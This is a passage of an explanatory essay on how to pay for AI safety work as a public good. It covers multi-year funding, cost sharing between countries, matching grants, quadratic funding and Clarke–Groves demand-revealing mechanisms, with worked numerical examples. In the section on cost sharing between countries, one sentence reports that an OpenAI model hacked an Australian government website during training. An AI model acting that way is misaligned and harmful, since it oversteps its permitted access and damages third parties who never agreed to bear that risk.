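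A shared service can also decline as members leave. Suppose it costs $18 million a year and has 18,000 members, each paying an equal fee of $1,000. If half of them leave, the fee doubles to $2,000, and each remaining member receives warnings from half as many members. Some of them will then consider leaving too. A shared record of AI incidents could shrink in the same way if a government funded it for several years and then told its users to pay.

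Yearly renewal is risky even when each renewal is likely. If a facility has a 10% chance of losing its money in any year, its chance of five uninterrupted years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. Specialists with better-paid offers elsewhere may leave rather than accept that risk. A government could reduce it by committing money for several years, requiring a year's notice before a cut and letting the facility build up a reserve. A six-month reserve for the illustrative $35 million annual budget would be $17.5 million. That is a lot of money to leave idle, but a similar reserve would have given MITRE's staff six months instead of a day.

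### Sharing the cost between countries

Taxes stop free-riding only within a country. When AISI publishes a test or warns an allied government about a model, other countries benefit without paying. They also share the risks. The Straits Times reports that an OpenAI model hacked an Australian government website during training, so Australia had to deal with an American company's accident.

In a statement of research priorities drawn up in Singapore with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) argue that research on managing AI's risks is often in the interest of rival states, at least where it doesn't touch sensitive intellectual property. They say states can share much of it with little harm to their competitive positions. That gives a state a good reason to share findings it already has, but not to pay for new ones, because it could wait for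 another state to produce them.

Many countries have little to share so far. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) used public information to assess 24 countries' preparations. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The countries generally did better at setting up institutions than at technical evaluation. Free-riding might explain some of these gaps, but so might a lack of money or experts.

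Suppose three countries are considering a joint institute that would cost $90 million a year. The largest country hosts most of the AI developers, and the smallest hosts none.

| $ million, unless marked | Large | Medium | Small | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the institute | 60 | 40 | 10 | 110 |
| Share of income | 60% | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Share of developers' activity | 80% | 20% | 0% | 100% |
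| Payment under equal shares | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| Payment by income | 54 | 27 | 9 | 90 |
| Payment by developers' location | 72 | 18 | 0 | 90 |

Splitting the cost equally is simple, but the small country would pay three times what the institute is worth to it. Splitting it by income leaves all three countries better off in this example, because their benefits happen to be roughly in line with income. The United Nations also divides its regular budget mainly by income, but caps each member's share at 22%. The cap limits how much the UN depends on one government, though it would be hard to apply in a group of three.

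Basing each country's share on where developers are located would put the bill closer to the source of the risk. The large country would lose $12 million and might refuse to join, unless it recovered the money through a levy on its developers. The countries would also have to agree on where a developer's activity takes place. If they counted headquarters, a company could train its models in the small country without adding to that country's bill. If they counted data centres, a country might refuse to host one to avoid paying more.

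None of these formulas removes the temptation to stay out. Under shares by income, the small country gains $1 million by joining. If it stays out, the other two together value the institute at $100 million, more than it costs, so they may go ahead and the small country would get its $10 million benefit without paying. The medium country is less able to do this, because without it the other two value the institute at only $70 million. Like a voluntary fund, the institute could attract small countries with benefits for members only, such as confidential findings, training for their officials or a say in which models it tests first.

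Joint funding can also begin without a treaty. Canada's and Australia's AI safety institutes both support the British-run Alignment Project, which spares them the cost of setting up equivalent programmes. The institutes also belong to an international network for comparing evaluation methods. According to the AI Security Institute, the network's members discussed points of agreement and open questions before India's AI summit in February 2026. Some duplication is still worth keeping, because if every country relied on CAISI for its tests, a budget dispute in Washington could leave all of them without an evaluator.

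### When public money displaces private gifts

Public money can replace private gifts instead of adding to them. In 1986, the economists Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian analysed the extreme case, in which donors care only about how much of the good exists. If the government taxes each donor less than it already gives and spends the money on the same good, each donor cuts its gift by the amount of the tax, and total funding doesn't change.

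Suppose a company has $100 million to divide between a safety facility and its own projects. It wants the facility's total to equal one-fifth of its own money plus whatever public money the facility receives. With m for the company's money after tax and T for the public grant, both in millions of dollars, its gift is

gift = (m + T) / 5 − T,

or zero if that is negative.

| How the government pays | Public money | Company's gift | Facility receives |
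|---|---|---|---|
| It pays nothing | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Fixed grant, from taxing the company | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Fixed grant, from other taxpayers | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| Larger fixed grant, from other taxpayers | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| A matching dollar for each dollar given | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The larger fixed grant costs taxpayers $20 million but gives the facility only $4 million more. Matching also costs taxpayers $20 million, but the facility gains the full amount. The company can't reduce its gift and let the government fill the gap, because every dollar it withholds also costs the facility a public dollar. In this example, matching leaves the company's gift unchanged. A different company might give more because each dollar achieves more, or less because it can reach its target with less of its own money.

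Companies that give for the warm glow or for publicity would react less to a fixed grant. Recipients can cause displacement too. James Andreoni and Abigail Payne studied more than 8,000 American charities and found in 2011 that a government grant reduced private giving by about 75% of the grant's value, almost entirely because the charities did less fundraising. Their result comes from ordinary charities rather than facilities with a few corporate donors, but it suggests that a government can limit displacement inexpensively by requiring a facility to keep asking for private money as a condition of its grant.

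The Alignment Project attracted £12 million after it started with public money, so its public backing didn't drive all private donors away. This doesn't show how much the companies would have given without that backing. They may have preferred to join a fund that already had staff, expert reviewers and a government's approval.

Displacement of private gifts is a minor concern for the shared facility at present, because private donors have given so little that losing all their gifts would barely affect the budget. Once those gifts have fallen to zero, each extra public dollar adds a full dollar to the budget.

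Matching becomes more useful if developers start to give more. It works only if the government refuses to make up the shortfall when gifts decline, since a donor that expects it to do so will treat the public money as a fixed grant. The government also has to exclude gifts that companies had already promised, or it will pay to match money that was coming anyway. A cap on the match limits public spending, but a company that has reached the cap gets no further encouragement to give.

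Matching also makes a facility's income less stable. If the government matches a company's gift dollar for dollar and the company cuts that gift from $10 million to $5 million, the facility's income from the two falls from $20 million to $10 million. Matching, like a risk charge, therefore suits research grants better than permanent salaries, which need a fixed multi-year grant.

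## Matching donations from the public

The right rate for matching donations depends on how many people benefit from a project and by how much. A government usually can't tell, so when it matches gifts dollar for dollar, it is guessing. Quadratic funding is a matching rule that calculates the rate from the donations themselves. It helps projects with many small donors the most, whereas AI safety currently gets most of its private money from a few large funds.

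### Private money in 2026

Coefficient Giving is one of the largest of these funders. Its biggest AI safety grant so far was $160 million, according to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* (2026), an appeal from a platform that runs several smaller funding channels. That is more than four times the illustrative annual budget for a shared facility and response team.

Staff at large funders usually assess applications one at a time, so critics complain that the amount funders can grant depends on their number of staff rather than their money. In 2025, three people on Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team investigated more than $140 million of grants, or about $47 million per person. Much more money may be coming, since Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and Manifund's *Find funding fast* predicts large sums from Anthropic's employees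 and the OpenAI Foundation. If giving grew tenfold, each of the three would have to investigate about $470 million of grants.

Manifund proposes regranting instead, in which donors give selected individuals a budget to spend as they judge best. In 2025, 13 regrantors gave away $2 million. For 2026, Manifund wants $5 million, with budgets of $200,000 for 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 for 20 others. Finding a good part-time regrantor is easier than hiring and training a full-time one, but at 35 regrantors per $5 million, giving away $1 billion would still take 7,000 of them, unless their budgets grew.

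Manifund's main evidence is a $143,000 grant that helped start the research group Timaeus in 2023. Timaeus later merged into the organisation that won the $160 million. Manifund estimates that its early stake would now be worth $7.6 million, more than all its regranting has cost. But Manifund picked this example after seeing how it turned out, and measures success by later fundraising. The example shows that regrantors found something a large funder would like, but not that the research made AI safer.

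The funding channels for smaller projects and donors are modest. One is a new $1 million public grant round, whose organisers are also building a list of projects with their funding needs and track records. Another is a microgrant programme that has made ten grants of $10,000. AI Safety Camp, a training programme, offered to match donations one-to-one until the end of March 2026, with up to $50,000 left to claim.

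### Pooled judgements and payment after results

The match for AI Safety Camp came from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, where several recommenders study the same applications. Each recommender estimates how much good another dollar to each applicant would do, given the funding that applicant already has. The donors say how much they trust each recommender, and software combines both sets of answers into a list of grants.

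The Survival and Flourishing Fund now makes some of its grants as matching pledges, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). To claim a $150,000 pledge, an applicant has to raise $50,000 elsewhere if the matching rate is three to one, or $300,000 if it is one to two. Applicants who accepted such a pledge got a better evaluation, because the fund's money would bring in money from others. The fund also hopes that recipients with more donors will be more independent.

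It is easier to judge what a project has achieved than to predict what it will achieve, so some funders pay after the results are in. Investors pay for the work in return for shares in an "impact certificate". Later, a funder buys the certificate for what it thinks the results are worth. Manifund tried this for forecasting projects with a prize pool of $20,000–40,000. The process worked, though the projects seemed slightly worse than those in an earlier ordinary grant round. A second trial, attached to an essay contest about AI, attracted five essays, and Manifund scored the trial two out of ten.

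The buyer can also be a group of voters. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) analyses such votes on Optimism, a blockchain network that pays for finished work. Under quadratic voting, a voter who assigns 100 tokens to a project gives it √100 = 10 votes. Two voters with different favourites can each get more votes for their own by trading support. If each splits 100 tokens evenly between the two projects, each project gets 2 × √50, or about 14 votes, instead of 10.

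Payment after results would work well for a finished test suite, but it works badly for an incident-response team because the team's best results are accidents that didn't happen.

### The quadratic rule

Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018), in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, proposed a rule that needs no grantmaker to rank projects. Take the square root of each donation, add up the roots and square the total. Donations of 9, 4 and 1 give a project

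(√9 + √4 + √1)² = (3 + 2 + 1)² = 36.

The donors supplied 14, so the match is 22. A single donation of 14 gives (√14)² = 14, with no match at all.

*Some thoughts on quadratic funding* explains the rule with a drawing in which each donation is the area of a small square. Donations of 9, 4 and 1 are squares with sides of 3, 2 and 1. Placed corner to corner along the diagonal, they span a large square with a side of 6, and the match equals the area they leave uncovered. That area consists of two rectangles for each pair of donors, so the match is 2 × (3×2 + 3×1 + 2×1) = 22. A lone donor gets no match because there are no pairs.

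To see why selfish donors then give the right amount, write c for one donor's gift and S for the sum of everyone's square roots. The project receives S². A small increase in c raises √c by 1/(2√c) per dollar, and this raises S² by 2S times as much. Each extra dollar from that donor therefore adds S/√c to the project. If b is the benefit the donor gets from one more dollar of project funding, the donor keeps giving until

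b × S/√c = 1, or b = √c/S.

That is the donor's share of the summed square roots, and everyone's shares add up to one.

| Gift | Square root | Funding added by one more dollar | Donor's own benefit from the project's last dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.17 |
| Total: 14 | 6 | | 1.00 |

The last dollar spent on the project yields one dollar of total benefit, which is Samuelson's condition. A fixed match can't meet this condition for every project. New York City, for instance, matched small political donations six to one, so each dollar donated added seven dollars of funding. That match would be right for a cause with seven equal beneficiaries, too generous for one with three, and too small for one with a thousand.

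The rule fails the test of budget balance by design, since a sponsor has to supply the match. For a popular project, the match is nearly all the money. If 10,000 people benefit equally from a facility that should receive $35 million, each gives 35 cents. Their donations total $3,500, and the sponsor pays the rest. The donations serve mainly to show the sponsor what the project is worth.

If donors pay for the match through their own taxes and take this into account, they give less. Buterin and colleagues show that donors may then stop giving when the last dollar still yields about two dollars of benefit. Funding the match with a philanthropist's money avoids this problem, but that money will run out sooner.

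### Fake donors, friends and empty pools

The rule treats one person with fourteen accounts the same as fourteen people. Someone who gives 1 from each of fourteen accounts raises 196 for a project, 182 of it from the matching fund. If the project is their own, the 182 is profit.

Real people can collude to the same effect, though they have some reason to cheat one another. Buterin and colleagues imagine 100 people who each give $1,000 to a sham project, under a version of the rule that pays a tenth of the full amount. The project receives $1 million, and each member takes out $10,000. If one member secretly gives nothing, the project still receives $980,100. That member's share falls by $199, but they save $1,000. A large cartel will therefore tend to fall apart unless it can check who paid.

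The best data on real donors come from Gitcoin, a platform that uses the rule to fund open-source software. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (Pasquini 2020) examines two of its rounds from late 2020. At least 20% of project teams' gifts to other projects were reciprocated by the other project's team. Teams may have traded gifts to get matching money, but this doesn't prove collusion, because software developers often use and admire one another's work.

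Those rounds lasted 19 and 16 days, but in the main categories the match owed to projects exceeded the money available in less than four days. Gitcoin then scaled every match down by the same factor. Suppose one project is due a match of 182 and another is due 22, but the pool holds only 51. Each gets a quarter of its match, or 45.5 and 5.5. If the first project's donors are fake, the fraud has reduced the second project's match from 22 to 5.5.

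Scaling down the match also weakens the incentive to give. With many donors and a quarter of the full match, people stop giving when another dollar would still yield about $4 of benefit. That shortfall is serious but much smaller than without matching, when 1,000 equal beneficiaries would stop giving while another dollar would still yield $1,000 of benefit. Buterin and colleagues argue that a limited pool at least leaves all projects short by about the same factor. Pasquini finds that the shortfalls differ between projects, and that the differences grow as the pool shrinks relative to what the formula requires. *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (2022) points out that once the pool is exhausted, donations move the match from one project to another rather than increase it. A supporter of a test laboratory could then raise its match only by lowering the match for another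 project, such as an incident database.

### Guessing what others will give

The derivation also assumes that each donor knows how much the project is worth to the others. Suppose A's benefit from the next dollar is 8/F, where F is the project's total funding. B's is 3/F or 24/F with equal probability, and only B knows which. The right amount of funding is therefore 11 or 32. A has to choose one gift for both cases, and its best choice is 4. B then gives 1 or 16.

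| B's type | A gives | B gives | Project receives | Right amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low value | 4 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| High value | 4 | 16 | 36 | 32 |

The errors do little harm here, but in *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information*, Freitas and Maldonado (2022) estimated numerically that the loss grows with the number of donors and with the uncertainty about what they will give. They also proved that the rule gets the amount exactly right only in special cases. One is when every donor's marginal benefit falls in proportion to 1/√F, because a donor's best gift then doesn't depend on what anyone else does. There is no particular reason to expect safety work to have that property. Quadratic voting, by contrast, gets closer to the right decision as the number of voters grows, so its good results don't carry over to funding.

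### When donors care about others

People who donate to AI safety often do so partly for other people's sake. Ordinary fundraising needs more of this concern, but the quadratic rule already corrects for the benefit to other donors. Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) prove in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that under this rule, any concern donors have for one another leads to too much funding.

Suppose each of four donors counts half of everyone else's benefit as well as all of its own, but ignores the cost to whoever pays for the match. In the terms used for such preferences, its altruism weight is 0.5. For each donor, giving now stops when

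own benefit + 0.5 × the other three donors' benefit = √c/S.

The right-hand sides of the four donors' equations still add up to one. On the left, each donor's benefit appears once in full and three times at half weight, for a total weight of 2.5. The total benefit from the last dollar is therefore 1/2.5, or 0.40. If total marginal benefit is 100/F, the project should receive 100 but gets 250, and the extra 150 buys only about 92 of benefit.

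The donors overspend because they don't consider the cost to whoever pays the match. If they also gave that cost half weight, the two effects would cancel exactly, and the last dollar would again yield one dollar of benefit. A sponsor might therefore reduce overfunding by making clear who pays for the match, though donors may feel little sympathy for a rich foundation or a tax authority.

Most people who benefit from AI safety will never donate to it, and this changes the result. Suppose 1,000 people benefit equally and 100 of them donate. Selfish donors stop when the last dollar still yields $10 of benefit, because the rule doesn't count the benefit to the other 900. If each donor counts 1% of everyone else's benefit, the last dollar yields about $0.91, close to the ideal of $1. At 50%, it yields $0.02. Some altruism helps because it accounts for people who don't donate, but a sponsor can't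 choose how altruistic donors are.

When the pool is limited, a project with many donors can draw money away from one that benefits more people. Miller and colleagues give an example in which one project benefits two people and another benefits only one, who has many generous friends. As more of those friends donate, the second project receives almost the whole pool. Miller and colleagues also interviewed eight volunteer managers of Gitcoin rounds, and six said the rule rewarded popularity too much. A safety project might gain more from publicity than from better tests.

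### Repairs and their costs

| Repair | What it helps with | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Fake donors | Privacy, and donors who give up |
| Audits of small groups with large matches, and fines | Fraud and tight cartels | Staff time; honest groups also come under suspicion |
| Paying only part of the match | Limited pools; fraud needs more accounts to pay off | All projects receive too little |
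| A maximum share for each project | One project taking the pool | A facility that deserves most of the money can't get it |
| Negative donations | Sham or harmful projects | Opponents can defund good ones |
| Discounting like-minded groups | Collusion and mutual concern | Honest agreement earns less |

Negative donations would be especially dangerous for evaluators, because a developer that disliked an evaluator's findings could cut the evaluator's funding by more than it spent. If an opponent of the project in the first example pays 4 to subtract a root of 2, the project's funding falls by 20, from 36 to (3 + 2 + 1 − 2)² = 16.

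Miller and colleagues proposed the last repair in the table, and Gitcoin uses it. It sorts donors into groups and pays a match only when members of different groups support the same project. Suppose fourteen people give 1 each. The original rule pays a match of 182. With the repair, the match is zero if all fourteen belong to one group, and 2 × √(7 × 7) = 14 if they are split evenly between two groups.

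Gitcoin knows little about its donors, so it infers their groups from the projects they support. One manager complained that people who independently conclude that the same project is good lose part of their match. Four of the eight worried that smaller matches would discourage people from taking part, although all eight thought the new rule distributed money better. In simulations with 25 donors, the new rule came at least as close to the best total outcome as the original did. These findings are encouraging, but they come from the rule's designers, and the simulation results depend on the kinds of donors they assumed.

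Since late 2023, Gitcoin's platform has hosted 38 rounds that distributed about $4.5 million, an average of roughly $118,000 per round. In 32 of them, the managers chose the new rule or a blend of the old and new rules. The money from all 38 rounds would cover less than two months of the illustrative budget.

### A round that included AI safety

In August 2024, Manifund ran a $200,000 round for projects in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its resources. According to Manifund's *Announcing the $200k EA Community Choice*, each participant would receive $100 to $800 to give to projects, and their choices would decide how to divide $100,000 in matching funds. If the other $100,000 went to participants, there were between 125 and 1,000 of them.

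AI safety was a small part of the round. The payments listed on Manifund's *EA Community Choice* page include $2,566 for 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, and $96 for a project that tested messages about catastrophic risks from AI. Manifund said it was open to a similar round for technical AI safety projects.

Participants could add their own money, but those who gave away only Manifund's money gave up nothing except the chance to support other projects. Their choices therefore show which projects they preferred, but not whether any of the projects was worth its cost. The round resembled a vote on how to divide a fixed budget, and the proof that donors fund the right amount doesn't apply to it.

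The published accounts show no clear sign of collusion, but one shows how hard collusion would be to define. In *Evaluations from Manifund's EA Community Choice initiative*, a participant describes choosing projects with a partner. The money had run out before the partner could claim any, so the two allocated $600 together. If both had received money and agreed on the same projects, the formula would have treated them as independent supporters and their conversation would have increased the match, though few people would call that fraud.

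### Matching developers' own donations

A scheme with a few companies as donors would avoid some of these problems. Trout wants the government to use his proposed indemnity fees to top up developers' research donations under the quadratic rule. Developers and partner institutions would propose the projects. If three developers gave one project $9 million, $4 million and $1 million, the government would add $22 million.

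Developers would give largely for a selfish reason, to lower their fees, and the matching rule requires selfish motives. If the fees accurately reflected the danger to the public, a project's value to developers would include the harm it prevented, even though the potential victims donated nothing. Fees based only on the size of a training run would give developers little reason to donate. Trout expects the fees to direct donations so well that projects would need minimal vetting, but he acknowledges that the matching rule needs more testing.

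Checking identities would be easier with companies than with thousands of individuals, but the government would need to count each corporate group as one donor. Otherwise a parent company could split a $10 million gift equally with its subsidiary, and the project would receive (√5 + √5)² = $20 million instead of $10 million.

Collusion would be harder to prevent, because the leading developers already meet regularly. Suppose two of them each plan to give $9 million to research at their own partner institution. Neither donation would be matched. If each instead gives $4.5 million to both projects, each project receives $18 million, half of it from the government. Trout recognises that the scheme would need defences against this, but a ban on trading donations would be hard to enforce, because the payments would look the same if both companies honestly valued both projects.

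## Asking participants what the good is worth to them

A levy can cover the cost of a safety facility without showing whether the facility is worth that cost. Donations reveal more about value, but under the quadratic rule a sponsor pays most of the bill. A third approach is to ask each participant what the facility is worth to it and set the payments so that it has nothing to gain by lying.

Without such payments, participants misstate what the good is worth to them, as in the four-party example. The facility there costs $100 million a year and is worth $60 million to A, $30 million to B, $20 million to C and $10 million to D. Participants understate the value if their payments rise with the stated value, and those in favour overstate it if everyone pays the same share whatever they say.

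Removing payments doesn't solve the problem either. The textbook *Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a theorem that Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s. If three or more outcomes are possible and participants may rank them in any order, the only truthful rule without payments lets one participant dictate the outcome. The theorem doesn't apply to a yes-or-no question, which participants can settle by voting, but a vote gives A's gain of 35 the same weight as C's loss of 5.

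### The pivotal mechanism

A demand-revealing scheme asks participants for their valuations and sets payments so that honest answers serve them best. The best-known example is the pivotal mechanism, also called the Clarke tax. It has three steps:

1. Fix each participant's share of the cost before asking anything.
2. Ask for valuations, subtract the cost shares and add up the net values. Go ahead if the total is at least zero.
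3. Check what the decision would have been without each participant's answer. A participant whose answer changed the decision pays the net loss that this causes the others, on top of any cost share it owes.

With equal shares of 25, the net values add up to 20, so the facility goes ahead.

| Party | Net value | Total for the other three | Decision without its answer | Extra charge | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
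| A | 35 | −15 | No | 15 | 20 |
| B | 5 | 15 | Yes | 0 | 5 |
| C | −5 | 25 | Yes | 0 | −5 |
| D | −15 | 35 | Yes | 0 | −15 |
| Total | 20 | | | 15 | 5 |

Only A changes the decision. The other three would lose 15 between them, so A pays 15 on top of its share, or 40 in all. B, C and D don't receive the 15.

A participant who opposes the facility can also owe the charge. If the facility were worth only 30 to A, the net values would be 5, 5, −5 and −15, which total −10, so the facility would not go ahead. Without D's answer, the total would be 5 and the facility would go ahead, so D would owe 5 for stopping it.

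### Why an honest answer is best

Let a participant's real net value be x, and let S be the sum of the net values the others report. The participant's answer affects only whether the good goes ahead. In each case, the participant ends up with the following.

| | The good goes ahead | The good does not go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| S is zero or more | x | −S |
| S is below zero | x + S | 0 |

In the first row, the participant prefers to go ahead if x is at least −S. In the second, it prefers to go ahead if x + S is at least zero. These are the same condition:

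x + S ≥ 0.

The administrator applies the same test when the participant reports x honestly, so an honest answer always produces the outcome that the participant prefers. A lie can change the outcome but not the amounts in the table, because they depend only on x and on what the others say. The proof works for every S, so it doesn't matter whether the others are honest.

For A, S is −15, so A can have the facility by paying an extra 15 or go without it. If A claims less than 40, the facility does not go ahead and A loses its gain of 20. If A claims 1,000, it still pays 40. For D, S is 35, so D would have to pay 35 to stop the facility and avoid a loss of 15.

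Exaggeration is also no longer free. If the facility were worth only 35 to A, A could still get it built by claiming 100, but would pay 40 instead of the 25 it would pay under plain equal shares.

The proof assumes that participants care only about their own outcome, as *Foundations of Computational Agents* notes, so moral or social motives could change the result.

### The Groves formula and its history

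The pivotal mechanism is one of a family of rules named after the economist Theodore Groves. Each participant pays its cost share if the good goes ahead, plus an extra payment of

h − S if the good goes ahead, and h if it does not.

The term h can be any amount that depends only on the others' answers. A negative payment means the participant receives money. The participant ends up with x + S − h if the good goes ahead and −h if it doesn't. Since x + S is the whole group's total and the participant can't affect h, it does best when the group does best.

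The pivotal mechanism sets h equal to S when S is positive and to zero otherwise. For A, h is 0 and S is −15, so the extra payment is 15. Setting h to zero for everyone would give participants the same incentive to report truthfully, but it would be very expensive. A would still pay 15, while B would receive 15, C 25 and D 35. Somebody outside the group would have to supply the remaining 60.

These rules surprised economists. *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting* (Tideman and Plassmann, 2016) recounts that many had stopped looking for a solution because Samuelson had warned that people gain by understating their valuations. William Vickrey took the first step in 1961, when he showed that people bid honestly in a sealed auction if the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, because their own bid then determines whether they win but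 not the price they pay if they do.

Edward Clarke applied a similar idea to public goods in 1971, as a doctoral student. According to *Tullock, Tideman, and the Origins of the Demand-Revealing Process* (Tideman, 2013), the economist Gordon Tullock didn't understand Clarke's paper but published it in *Public Choice* because it would be important if it was right. Groves and Martin Loeb, who didn't know of Clarke's work, proposed the same rule in 1975.

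A year later, Tideman and Tullock (1976) explained the rule in plainer terms in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices*. They blamed the neglect of Clarke's papers partly on his difficult writing.

In 1977 Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont showed that, under very general conditions, the Groves rules are the only truthful rules that always lead to the right decision. h is therefore the only part of the rule that a designer who wants both properties can choose.

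### When the good comes in amounts

For an incident-response team, the administrator asks participants what each additional block of capacity is worth to them. In the earlier example, a block costs 20 and the right number of blocks is three.

Suppose each party pays 5 per block. Without A's answer, the other three would compare each block's combined value to them with the 15 they pay for it.

| Block | Value to B, C and D | Their payment | Their net value |
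|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| 2 | 18 | 15 | 3 |
| 3 | 12 | 15 | −3 |

Without A, the others would stop at two blocks. A's answer adds a third, which costs the others 3, so A pays an extra 3. No other party's answer changes the number of blocks, so only A pays extra. The rule therefore satisfies Samuelson's condition and collects 63 for a team that costs 60.

### The money left over

In the facility example, the surplus of 15 is three-quarters of the group's gain, so it matters where the money goes. Dividing it among the participants would give them a reason to lie. If each party received a quarter, C would get 3.75. But if C claimed a valuation of 5 instead of 20, the facility would still go ahead, A's charge would rise to 30, and C would get 7.5.

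D could try the same trick by claiming zero. If C and D both did this, the claims would total only 95 and the facility would not go ahead. C would owe 15 and D would owe 20 for stopping it.

Tideman and Tullock conclude that the surplus must be wasted or given to people outside the group, though two communities could agree to swap surpluses. The facility shouldn't keep the money, because the participants would benefit from whatever it bought.

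In a large group, the surplus hardly matters. Tideman and Tullock estimated that if all Americans used the rule to set the federal budget, the extra charges would total about $2,000. But only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, and one of them could often change the decision.

Setting cost shares more nearly in proportion to the real valuations would shrink the surplus. With proportional shares of 50, 25, 16.7 and 8.3, every party gains from the facility, no party's answer changes the decision, and there is no surplus. Tideman and Tullock suggest appointing an official to set the shares and cutting that official's pay when the surplus is large. The official must not use participants' past answers, because participants would then understate their valuations this year to get a smaller share next year. This restriction is severe for a facility that asks the same few developers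 for money every year.

A different choice of h can't remove the surplus in every case without sometimes causing a deficit. Suppose two developers each pay 50 towards a facility that costs 100, and each values it at either 60 or 40. Their net values are 10 or −10. For the extra payments to cancel out, the two h amounts must add up to the group's total net value when the facility goes ahead, and to zero when it doesn't. Developer 1's h depends only on developer 2's answer, and the other way round, so the four possible cases require:

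- both high: h₁(high) + h₂(high) = 20
- both low: h₁(low) + h₂(low) = 0
- only developer 2 high: h₁(high) + h₂(low) = 0
- only developer 1 high: h₁(low) + h₂(high) = 0

The first two lines add up to 20, but the last two contain the same four amounts and add up to zero, so no choice of h satisfies all four lines.

According to *Sequential pivotal mechanisms for public project problems* (Apt and Estévez-Fernández, 2008), no truthful rule both makes the right decision in every case and always balances the budget. This holds whenever two or more participants share a project's cost equally and each may value it at anything from zero to its full cost.

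A scheme can sometimes return part of the surplus without harming honesty. For each participant, it calculates the smallest surplus that any answer from that participant could have produced, and refunds them a fraction of it. Since the refund doesn't depend on the participant's own answer, it gives them no reason to lie. In the four-party example, the refund is always zero. C gets nothing back, for instance, because if C had claimed 100, no single participant's answer would have changed the decision, so there would have been no surplus.

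Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2012) show in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* that when cost shares are unequal, some other Groves rules that avoid deficits never collect more than the pivotal mechanism and sometimes collect less, but that no such rule exists when shares are equal.

*Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (Apt, Conitzer and colleagues, 2008) points out that a group can be better off if it accepts an occasional wrong decision. For example, the scheme could ignore D's answer, let A, B and C decide, and give D any surplus. Their net values of 35, 5 and −5 add up to 35, so the facility would go ahead. None of them would owe an extra charge, so the group would keep its full gain of 20 instead of 5. The drawback is that the facility could also go ahead when A, B and C together gained only 10 and D lost 15.

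Participants could also answer in turn, each knowing the earlier answers. Suppose A claims 60, B claims 30 and C sees that its own 20 will take the total past 100. C could then claim 100, which wouldn't change the decision or C's payment but would save A its charge of 15. Apt and Estévez-Fernández show that some order of participants always removes the surplus if they behave this way. But C gains nothing by helping A, and the administrator would have to find the right order without knowing the valuations.

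### Participants who lose

C loses 5 and D loses 15, so neither would join voluntarily. The scheme needs a law or binding agreement that commits all parties before they know how a particular decision will turn out. Compensating the losers would remove the incentive to report honestly, because C would then claim a larger loss than it had.

Requiring honesty to be the best strategy only on average doesn't remove the conflict with voluntary participation. In 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite studied a buyer and a seller who each keep their valuation private and can't be sure that a trade is worthwhile. They showed that even under this weaker requirement, no rule can bring about every worthwhile trade, balance the budget and leave both sides willing to take part. Bierbrauer and Hellwig (2015) report in *Robustly Coalition-Proof Incentive Mechanisms for Public Good Provision are Voting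 Mechanisms* that later work on public goods found that free-riding becomes more serious as the group grows.

A compulsory scheme could also seriously harm one member. Tideman and Tullock imagine a proposal to demolish somebody's house and turn the site into a park. Developers might vote to publish a rival's confidential test results. If the others gained more than the rival lost, the plan would pass and the rival would get no compensation. The agreement that sets up the scheme should therefore limit what participants can decide this way.

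### Collusion

The proof of truthfulness covers only a participant who lies alone. If A and B each claim that the facility is worth 1,000 to them, it would go ahead even if either one's answer were left out, so neither pays the extra charge, and A saves 15.

Collusion can also get a facility funded when it isn't worth its cost. Suppose C and D get no value from it. The real total value is then 90, so the facility wouldn't be funded if everyone answered honestly. If A and B each claim 1,000, it is funded and each party pays 25. A gains 35 and B gains 5, but C and D lose 25 each, which leaves the group 10 worse off.

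The two companies do have to trust each other. If A claims 1,000 but B answers honestly, A owes an extra 45 and ends up 10 worse off than without the facility. B neither gains nor loses by letting A down, but companies that meet regularly have good reason to keep such a promise. Capping claims at the facility's cost would not help, because A and B would avoid the extra charge just as easily by claiming 100 each.

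A company that can register more than once can collude without a partner. Mazorra (2024), in *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods*, analyses a version of the mechanism without fixed cost shares. Two participants each value a good at a third of its cost, so it should not go ahead. One of them registers two fake participants, each claiming to value the good at its full cost. The good then goes ahead and no participant owes anything, so the organiser pays the full cost. As with matched donations, an AI scheme would have to count each corporate group only once.

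Opponents can collude too. In an example from Bierbrauer and Hellwig, ten people consider a project that costs 4 per person. It is worth 10 to three of them and 3 to the other seven, for a total of 51 against a cost of 40. Under the pivotal mechanism it goes ahead and everyone pays 4, so the seven lose 1 each. The seven can block it, without paying one another, by all claiming zero. The total then falls to 30, the project does not go ahead and nobody pays anything.

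Bierbrauer and Hellwig then ask which rules no group could manipulate. They consider a good that is either provided or not, and rules that treat participants with the same valuation alike. They require that no individual can gain by lying alone and no group can gain by lying together, whatever the participants believe about one another. Under some technical conditions, only voting rules qualify. Under these rules, everyone pays the same amount, which depends only on whether the good is provided. That decision depends only on how many participants gain at that price, not on how much they gain or lose.

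The vote needn't require a simple majority. At 25 each, A and B would vote for the facility and C and D against it. If two votes are enough, the facility goes ahead, but it would also go ahead if it were worth 30 each to A and B and nothing to the others, a total of only 60. If three votes are needed, the group turns down a facility worth 120.

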